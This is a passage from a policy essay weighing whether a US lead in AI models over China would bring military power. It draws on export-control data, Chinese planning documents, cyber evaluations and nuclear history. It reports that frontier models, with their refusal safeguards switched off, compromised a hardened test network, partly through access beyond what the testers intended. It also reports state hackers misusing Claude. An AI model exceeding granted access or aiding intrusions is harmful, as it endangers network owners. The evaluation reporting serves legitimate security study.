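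| Policy | What Washington does | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking struggles | 2030, if it does well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Lets Chinese companies rent American chips through big American cloud companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | Enforces limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200 | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Both scenarios assume that Washington stops smuggling and unregulated renting, which it has not yet done. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two is most likely, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its technology advisers keep changing.

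By the same rough calculation as before, a ratio of three gives a lead of about six months, and a ratio of 17 gives about 16 months. The difference matters, but the lead grows much more slowly than the ratio. The calculation leaves out the compounding that Anthropic expects once AI does most of the research. That compounding would increase the lead from the larger ratio.

### What nobody can observe

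Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, just after the first controls, so it has no data from before them to compare with. Open models have since come closer to the frontier, which could mean that the controls failed or that China would be level or ahead without them.

The controls explain only part of the American lead in compute. American companies have more capital and revenue, as Anthropic points out, and would probably have bought more chips than their Chinese rivals in an open market, though nobody knows how many more.

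The coming year will provide better evidence, but it won't isolate the effect of the controls. The remote access rule took effect while American developers were getting better at stopping distillation. If Chinese models are delayed in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

The gap in months also doesn't show how much China's progress depends on the United States, which matters to anyone thinking of slowing American AI down. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's capabilities into those it produces with its own chips, people and data, and those it gets from the United States through smuggling, distillation, spying and the use of American models in research. If the gap is six months, a six-month American pause could use up the whole lead if most of China's capabilities are homegrown, but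 Chinese progress would slow as well if most come from the United States.

All this supports a modest version of premise 1. The United States has led in models since at least 2023, despite leaky controls and determined competitors, so it can evidently win a lead and hold it for some years. Whether it can get the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for is much less clear. The widest gap Epoch found in three years was 14 months, and recent estimates are mostly about half that or less. A longer lead would probably require a combination of strict enforcement, less distillation and disappointing progress in Chinese chipmaking, unless self-improving AI helps the leader more than past progress has. Until there is evidence of that, the rest of the leadership argument has to assume a lead in models of several months.

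## What does China want from AI, and does it see a race?

The significance of a US lead of several months depends on whether China is trying to overtake the US or is mostly putting AI into factories. China's leaders have said since 2017 that they want the country to lead in AI. Many Americans also say that China is racing to build superintelligence first, but there is much less evidence for that.

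### What Beijing has committed itself to

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. The plan set targets for China to match the leading countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025 and be a world leader in AI overall by 2030. The South China Morning Post opinion column *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* went further, describing the plan as a programme to overtake the United States. American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

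By August 2025, China's emphasis had moved from inventing AI to using it. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) instructs ministries and provinces to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and foreign cooperation. The council wants take-up of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are easier to meet than they look, because phones and cars with AI count as smart devices.

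To meet them, the council promised public money, government purchasing, and support for Chinese AI chips and very large computing clusters. It also encouraged universities to give course credit for open-source work. The follow-up for industry, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, has similar priorities. Officials want 1,000 companies to serve as examples for the rest, and three to five general-purpose models in serious use in manufacturing. Transformer points out that the AI+ programme does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks.

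In July 2025, the same month as Trump's action plan, Premier Li Qiang announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. He called on countries to keep AI safe and controllable, spread its benefits, and develop common technical standards. In its AI+ programme, China also says the United Nations should be the main channel for global rules, and promises to help poorer countries build their own AI. These are mostly appeals and offers to other governments, so it would be hard to show that China had broken them. They could still win China influence, since countries that rely on its models and training have a reason to listen to it about rules. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng compares the Shanghai plan with Trump's. His subtitle is Mao's phrase about encircling the cities from the countryside, which suggests that he sees a contest.

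China's fifteenth five-year plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, guides policy until 2030. It mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In the plan, the government promises to build national computing hubs, buy computing services and lower the cost of compute for small companies. It also says that China must "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition" (EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*).

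The same plan has half a sentence on AGI, which says the government will "explore" paths to developing it. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document. A commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* replied that the Chinese phrase had been in government AI plans since 2017, and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" may be a better translation. The verb "explore" is mild compared with the plan's language elsewhere about storming heavily fortified positions.

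### The case that the race is an American story

In his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge University who studies the risks of AI, made the best-known case against the idea that China is in a race. He concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He argues that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American ones racing each other (reproduced in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*).

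He does not dismiss superintelligence, and he thinks it plausible that AI will eventually let whoever is ahead stay ahead indefinitely. This is partly why the story worries him, since a false account of a race could cause a real one.

Half of Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence is about China. *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, which he wrote with the independent researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China, found no sign of a huge state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was close and thought current methods were promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports.

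One of his co-authors wrote in Transformer that China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread everywhere and gave no country a monopoly. The co-author also cited Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI. Zhu doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI, and believes that AGI will need a body to act in the physical world. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* reports that a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said AGI interested some people but was not driving Party policy or investment.

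Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and a leading advocate of racing, urged the United States in 2024 to keep a healthy lead. But even he implied that China's leaders had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, writing in Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* of what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI".

Transformer's weakest point is its claim that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project would require. The five-year plan calls for more work on the national network that pools computing power. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that this network sends jobs to whichever data centres have spare capacity. A giant training run, by contrast, needs its chips in one place. The plan's interest in "ultra-large" clusters fits a frontier project better, though such clusters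 can also serve ordinary companies.

The other half of the evidence concerns the Americans who say China is racing and what they stand to gain. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, at a Senate hearing after a data scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal.

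This explains how the story spread, but does not show whether it is true. Transformer and Ó hÉigeartaigh also draw on the same research, so they are not independent sources. In Transformer's favour, its main funder also paid for work at CSET and RAND, two of the institutions whose influence on chip policy it criticises. Ó hÉigeartaigh once put more weight on China's own conduct. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned about race rhetoric but said it also reflected real shifts in strategy, such as China's announcement of its goals for global leadership.

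### Signs that China competes at the frontier

Chinese companies are trying to build the best models, and some of their leaders share Altman's ambitions. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues cite that report when they count Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence. By October 2025, NBC News was reporting that people in China had started to talk about superintelligence and that some in the United States had noticed.

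Transformer replies that Chinese companies spend a fraction of what their American rivals do. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because Zhipu is small compared with Alibaba. Spending is also better evidence of what companies can afford than of what they want, since a company can try as hard as it can to compete and still fall behind.

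Amadori and colleagues report that the Chinese government has also announced an investment of one trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in AI and robotics. How much this advances frontier AI depends on how many years the money covers and how much of it goes to robots. They also cite reports that Chinese AI leaders were warned not to travel to the United States, in case the Americans pressed them for secrets or detained them as bargaining chips. These warnings suggest that the government sees AI as more than an ordinary industry.

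China also wants AI for its military. According to the defence publication Janes, the five-year plan prioritises the shift towards "intelligentised" warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI helps to gather information, make decisions and control weapons. The plan emphasises AI, unmanned and autonomous systems, and networks. China is plainly competing with the United States here, but none of this requires superintelligence. A drone that can find its target without a pilot, for example, needs a small, reliable model that runs on the drone.

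Chorzempa sees "striking similarities" between the five-year plan and Trump's action plan. Both present AI as crucial to strategic competition and call for developing it faster and spreading open models. He thinks they differ most over the role of the state, since China's government directs investment while the US government is supposed to get out of the way. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that Beijing puts adoption first "rather than focusing exclusively on frontier innovation". Chinese policy still leaves plenty of room for frontier work.

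So Ó hÉigeartaigh's view is well supported for the state but less so for the companies. In October 2026, with a year more evidence than he and Loke had, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, though they specified that this was how it talked and behaved "in public". A secret programme is possible, but chips are scarce and big data centres are hard to hide.

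### How American policy changed Chinese aims

Beijing was pushing for home-made chips before the American controls, and The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* traces the Party's attitude to technology to its role in rescuing China from foreign aggression and internal collapse. But the controls changed Beijing's plans. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute notes in DigiChina's forum that officials drafted the 2021 five-year plan before the sweeping American restrictions, and treated chips and AI as part of ordinary modernisation. In the 2026 plan, they write about breaking bottlenecks and demand "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies.

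China's planners are also trying to waste less computing power. According to Schaefer, only about 28% of Chinese computing takes place in the cloud, compared with some 60% in the United States, so chips are spread across many small data centres that use them inefficiently. The planners want companies to move to big cloud providers and local officials to stop building data centres merely to meet targets. Schaefer says they are focusing on this because the remaining problems in advanced chipmaking are engineering ones, which the state can do little to speed up.

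Beijing has meanwhile made Nvidia's chips less welcome. In the summer of 2025, soon after Washington let H20 sales resume, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain a suspected hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied existed. A commentary from UTS (2025), an Australian university, argued that the signal China sent mattered more than whether the charge was true. It predicted that China would bar such chips from government and defence purchases and push harder to develop its own. Even if that prediction is wrong, the summons is awkward for those who want to keep China dependent on American hardware, because the Chinese government was discouraging the sales meant to create that dependence. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could add to China's suspicion.

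Rare earths gave China a way to retaliate against the United States. These metals go into magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for seven of them in response to Trump's tariffs. In October it announced much wider rules, days after Washington had extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by those on the Entity List. The wider rules would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended them for a year as part of a trade truce. Tariffs prompted the first round, so the rare-earth controls were not simply a reply to the chip controls, but China has learned to use export controls as the United States does.

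Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's "escalatory response" as building on each other. As Washington takes stronger measures to slow Chinese AI, a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

Beijing responded publicly to the three chip bills in July 2026, as senators prepared to add them to the defence bill. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China firmly rejected "inserting negative content about China" into the legislation. He said that supply chains result from market forces and business choices, and that damaging those chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He also told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology. His statement defended free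 trade and did not say who should lead in AI. It was less persuasive because China had just spent a year using its own export licences as a weapon.

### Wanting to lead, racing, and reacting

China's government said in 2017 that it wants to lead in AI, and it has since backed that aim with money and industrial policy. American debate tends to merge this aim with a belief that one invention will decide the whole competition, but a country can want the largest AI industry or the most widely used models without believing that.

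The evidence to date is that the Chinese state is not racing to superintelligence, though several Chinese companies would like to. One reason may be that China lacks the means. Kwan Yee Ng, who works on AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for Chinese laboratories because they have so few advanced chips and so little capital. Supporters of export controls could fairly claim this as a success. But Chinese policy showed no such race before October 2022 either, when Chinese companies could still buy the best chips.

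Nobody knows what Beijing would do if it believed the United States was close to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think it might feel compelled to race. It certainly knows that Americans have announced a race. A congressional commission proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, and the first line of Trump's action plan says the country is in a race for global dominance. Yet China's planners gave AGI only half a sentence in their March 2026 plan. They may have doubted that superintelligence was near, or that a government willing to sell China H200 chips was serious about racing. Either belief could change quickly. They finished the plan a month before Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed how fast models were improving.

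Many Americans assume that China would keep advancing AI even if the United States slowed down. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin called this "complete BS" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, but no one has tested the assumption. Xi Jinping told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), though he could easily say this whether or not he meant it.

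A Chinese participant's remark at the 2025 Shanghai conference is better evidence of how American rhetoric affects the Chinese debate, though it is one person's account, reported secondhand. The participant said the opening line of Trump's AI plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If others in China had the same experience, declaring a race weakens the Chinese officials and scientists most likely to oppose one.

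## Would a lead in AI models become military power?

The second premise of the leadership argument is that a lead in AI turns into power. In hacking, a lead of several months can already matter a great deal. It matters less for analyzing intelligence and planning attacks, and less still for drones and new weapons, which depend on factories and trained people as well as software.

### Breaking into computer networks

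A hacker has to find a flaw in the target's software, write code that exploits it, and move through the network without alerting anyone. Nearly all of this is work with text and code, which language models do well, and a government with enough chips can run a thousand copies of a model at once. Ben Buchanan, who wrote two books on cyber operations before he joined the White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, that finding flaws was harder than exploiting them and that the people who could do it were among the most important at any intelligence agency. He thought AI was only starting to help and did not want to "overhype" it.

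Models improved quickly after that. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built as a test. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

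Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for corporate staff, network management and research, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and runs software on each machine that looks for attacks. The model starts on a computer with a connection to the network but no password. It has to take control of the research division's Windows machines by stealing a scrambled copy of the administrator's password. The testers gave the models this goal and no hints, and they had planted no weakness to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December:

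| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two newer models formed hypotheses about how the network worked, tested them experimentally, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier networks. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

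The conditions limit what follows from this. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists them in detail.

- The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do, but a government that wanted to use a model for hacking would presumably get a version without safeguards too.
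- Nobody was defending the network. A security team has a good chance of noticing an intruder who stays for 15 hours, and could cut it off. For military targets this is probably the most important limit.
- The models had more access than the institute intended. A badly configured router let them disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected machines directly, so they never had to break through the outer layer first.
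- One of Windows' main protections for stored passwords was off, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also unlike most organisations' networks because it was small and had no cloud services or real users. These differences did not always help the models, since real companies have forgotten old servers and careless employees that attackers can exploit. Better supporting software, more money or a human guiding the model might have improved the results.

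Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, another outside test, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top category. AISI still thinks its own results support OpenAI's decision to rate both new models "Critical" for cyber. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

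### What a few months are worth in hacking

The December test is good evidence that a small lead can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol never got into the network, while its successor got in every time. If two countries' models were one generation apart, only the country with the newer model would be able to get into a network like this.

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 estimate by AISI that the length of task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length is measured by the time a human expert would need. By a rough calculation, a country that is L months ahead can therefore handle tasks 2^(L/4.7) times as long, or about 2.4 times as long with a six-month lead. The newest models have beaten the trend, so the true figure may be higher.

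But a lead in models is only a national advantage if the other country can't use the same models. American companies sell access to theirs, and in late 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out key parts of their operations with little human help. Ordinary attacks don't require a frontier model. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks after September 2026, and that the attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to exploit well-known weaknesses. The lead matters most against targets with sound basic security, as armed forces should have.

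The leader can also use its months of lead to repair its own systems. Buchanan hopes that AI will eventually favour defenders, because programmers could run a perfect flaw-finder on their code before releasing it, but he expects a long and difficult transition. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. By then, software makers had issued record numbers of fixes. But a fix protects only those who install it, and an army may have thousands of old machines that it can't easily switch off.

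To turn a break-in into military power, a government also needs to know which systems matter and how to reach them, since many military networks aren't connected to the internet. It has to keep its access secret until the access is useful, then coordinate the attack with its other forces. These requirements make switching off an air-defence radar at the right moment much harder than stealing a password from a research company.

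China's government nevertheless takes the threat seriously. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, cited Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not accuse anyone of using them against China (Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

### Reading intelligence and choosing targets

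Spy agencies collect far more than their analysts can read. A better model can translate intercepted messages, summarise them, and find connections between reports that no single analyst has seen. It can also turn this material into a list of targets, suggest a weapon for each, and compare plans. But a country still needs satellites, intercepts and agents as sources, and computers cleared for secret material to run the model. Analysts also have to check the model's conclusions, because a fluent report can be wrong. Finding targets faster is of little use if the army has run out of missiles.

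The United States has used commercial models in military operations. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude, through the data company Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Journal later reported that the US command for the Middle East used Claude during strikes on Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. These reports show that the armed forces found the model useful, but not that it determined the outcome, because the United States was much stronger than Venezuela or Iran even without it.

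Evidence about China comes mostly from what its army has tried to buy. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the purchasing records in it:

- In October 2024 the army wanted Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network.
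- In January 2026 it wanted to buy servers for a new command system, on which its developers could use both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May it asked for comments on a plan to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet access, to write software and build AI agents.
- In July it specified DeepSeek for a training network where personnel practise hacking, and wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

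It also wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. Much military AI is office work of this kind. The committees identified no live operation in which the army had used DeepSeek, but they did report several visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a Chinese military cyber unit. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the unit and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

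In 2025 Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and purchasing records. The Decoder reported that several of the purchasing documents named DeepSeek, only one named Qwen, and 35 patent filings mentioned restricted Nvidia chips such as the A100. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this (*DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*). Even if true, it means only that the system was 3,600 times faster. The researchers would still need to show that officers who used it made better plans, which a simulation can't fully settle.

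According to the CNAS report that Huxiu published in Chinese, Chinese models are already good enough for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but the Chinese army has not deployed them widely because they use too much power and respond too slowly. If so, more capable models would not remove the main obstacle, and being six months behind the Americans may hold the army back less than its shortage of efficient hardware does.

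### Drones and new weapons

Frontier models run in data centres, but a drone needs a model small enough for a light, battery-powered computer on board. That model has to react in a fraction of a second and keep working when the enemy jams the drone's radio. Having the best large model helps somewhat, because engineers can use a large model to train a small one. Chinese military researchers rely heavily on this technique, known as distillation.

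AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. Researchers at the army's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that drones could analyse live video and help choose targets after losing contact with their operators. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a small target-recognition model in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. A military intelligence unit in Beijing wanted help with secret source code but could not routinely send it to a foreign company's model. Its researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise some military code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model for use inside the army's own networks.

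GPT-3.5, an American model from 2022, was far from the frontier when they published, but the unit still got what it wanted from it. A lead of several months hardly matters for work like this, and a rival can close part of it by copying.

The state-owned arms maker Norinco has shown a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to The Jerusalem Post. Beihang University is using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow, low-flying targets, which would include other drones. How much of this the army has in service is a state secret.

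Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a lead in AI would enable China to dominate democracies militarily, and gives AI-driven drones as an example. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that drones "do not materialize because a model posts a higher benchmark score". Someone has to design the aircraft, find the minerals, build the factories, supply the energy, train the units and get everything to the battlefield. Bauschard writes a newsletter on AI and education and is not a military specialist, but the point is strong. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and refines most of the rare earths used in their motors.

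Suppose a better AI model doubles the share of American drones that hit their targets, from 20% to 40%. If the United States has 1,000 of these drones and China has 10,000 of the less accurate kind, the Americans score 400 hits and the Chinese 2,000. These numbers are invented, but China's manufacturing lead is real. The better model gives the Americans 200 more hits, but it can't make up for a tenfold difference in production. This makes Amodei's warning more plausible for China than for the United States, because a Chinese lead in models would add to its lead in manufacturing.

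Public evidence is thinnest for weapons research. Buchanan says the Biden administration justified its first chip controls partly by the chips' use in work on codes and nuclear weapons. A better model could search for new materials, run simulations and write control software, but engineers would still have to build and test prototypes and set up production. If a new missile takes ten years from design to service, and AI shortens only the design stage, a rival whose models are six months behind will lose little time.

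### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding has the most developed theory of why a lead in invention might bring little power. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the most important technologies, such as electricity, have uses in almost every industry and take decades to raise productivity. The country that gains most is the one that spreads them through its whole economy, which requires large numbers of competent engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. Ding rejects the common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

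Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. Britain rose in the first because it had many mechanics who could install and adapt machinery, although other countries had excellent scientists. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the strongest economy, largely by spreading the use of machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake them. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because it put computers to use more widely and trained more people to program them.

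For AI, this means a country should worry less about who has the best model this month than about how many companies and military units can use a good one. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at inventing technologies than at spreading them, so this does not mean that China will win.

Ding's evidence comes from only three cases, all about economies over several decades. Economic strength usually becomes military strength eventually, but a war in 2028 would depend on the forces that exist in 2028. Some inventions also change war without spreading through the economy. The United States needed only a few atomic bombs in 1945, and no retrained workforce. Hacking with AI seems closer to the atomic bomb than to electricity, because a few hundred specialists at one agency could use a new model on the day they received it. Ding's theory fits logistics, maintenance and the command of large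 forces much better.

Buchanan supports the race to the frontier but shares some of Ding's worry. He divides the competition with China into three parts: making the best models, winning customers for them around the world, and using them for national security. More compute helps mainly with the first. He told ChinaTalk that even the best defence of the chip controls is that they provide time, and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points".

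A country could lead in AI models and still put them to military use later than its rival. Its lead in military use equals its lead in models, plus the time the rival's forces take to adopt a model, minus the time its own forces take. If American models are six months ahead, but the Pentagon needs 12 months to adopt one and the Chinese army needs four, the American lead in military use is 6 + 4 − 12 = −2 months. The Chinese army would be using a model of that quality two months before the American military.

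In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to make new AI models available within 30 days of their public release. If the Pentagon meets that deadline, most of the US lead in models will survive the delay. But delivering the models is easier than reorganizing the military to use them. Buchanan compares that reorganization to the way factory owners had to redesign their buildings around engines and electricity, which is very close to Ding's account of why such changes take so long. Buchanan also fears that the government is losing the people who could do this work, and cites the dismissal of the National Security Agency's chief AI officer.

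Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects to talk of "the lead" that doesn't specify what the lead is in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He wants advocates of the race to say whether an advantage works reliably outside a test, is large enough to defeat countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release.

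The case for a cyber advantage is fairly strong on these questions. It is a lead in a specific capability that one side could use against the other. But nobody has publicly shown that it works against alert defenders, and it may last only until the rival's next generation of models. The case for a drone advantage is much weaker.

### If AI speeds up its own development

All of this assumes AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace. Recursive self-improvement would change the answer, even if China stayed the same number of months behind.

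The length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, so a model with a six-month lead can complete tasks 2.4 times as long. If AI researchers sped up progress so that the length doubled every month, the same lead would allow tasks 64 times as long (2^6). Delays in adoption would also matter more. An agency that waits a month to install a new model today gives up about 14% of the task length it could have had. At the faster pace, it would give up half.

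No one knows whether progress will come close to that speed. Buchanan's best evidence in 2025 was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that found a 23% better way of doing a calculation central to training AI. That gain was useful, but it was far from a process that runs without people.

Of the routes to power, hacking, intelligence analysis and planning would improve first because they are mostly software. Drones and missiles would still have to be built in factories, and a country can't double its factories every month, although a sufficiently capable AI might help it build factories faster. If AI were the exception that Ding allows for, the leading country might find its rival's flaws and repair its own long before the rival could respond, and premise 2 would be much stronger.

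Even then the rival would have options. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Buchanan, asked what would happen to a country with ten times as many data centres if the power went out or drones flew into them. Buchanan answered that he would never advise a country either to stake its whole future on superintelligence or to give up pre-eminence in AI.

Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories and logistics irrelevant. He points out that Amodei warns of AI systems escaping human control but, when discussing China, treats the same systems as obedient tools of governments. Amodei proposes that democracies slow down by up to the length of their lead, so that they can develop AI more carefully without letting China pass them. Using the lead this way would leave less of it to turn into military power.

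## Did leading in nuclear weapons and space let the United States set peaceful rules?

Even if a lead in AI becomes military power, the leader still has to turn that power into rules that other countries keep (premise 3). Nobody can test this premise on AI yet, but space and nuclear science, which Kennedy compared in his Rice speech, both have a long enough history to test it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, and it could not get the rule it wanted in that time. It helped make several lasting rules in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons.

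### The nuclear monopoly

In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, expected the American and British nuclear lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only an international agreement could make anyone safe after that. Their estimate was about right, as the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States first dropped one on Japan.

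In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own all material that could be used to make a bomb. The committee did not think inspections alone would work, according to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American weapons plant. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority could ensure that no other country could build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

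The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* presents his cables to Stalin. A scientific adviser had warned Molotov that Moscow seemed to oppose inspection altogether. In November Stalin agreed to propose inspectors, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. The UN's atomic commission backed Baruch's terms in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

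*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that rivals will never see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. That was true of Baruch's plan, but a fairer plan might also have failed. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for him at the UN, said 40 years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb" and knew that President Truman would not give up his.

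Defenders of the leadership argument could reply that the nuclear monopoly gave the United States less power than it seems, since the country had only about ten bombs at the end of 1946. Still, no country has had a clearer lead in a weapon that mattered so much. That lead let the United States propose the first rules, but also gave the Soviet Union a reason to reject them.

### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

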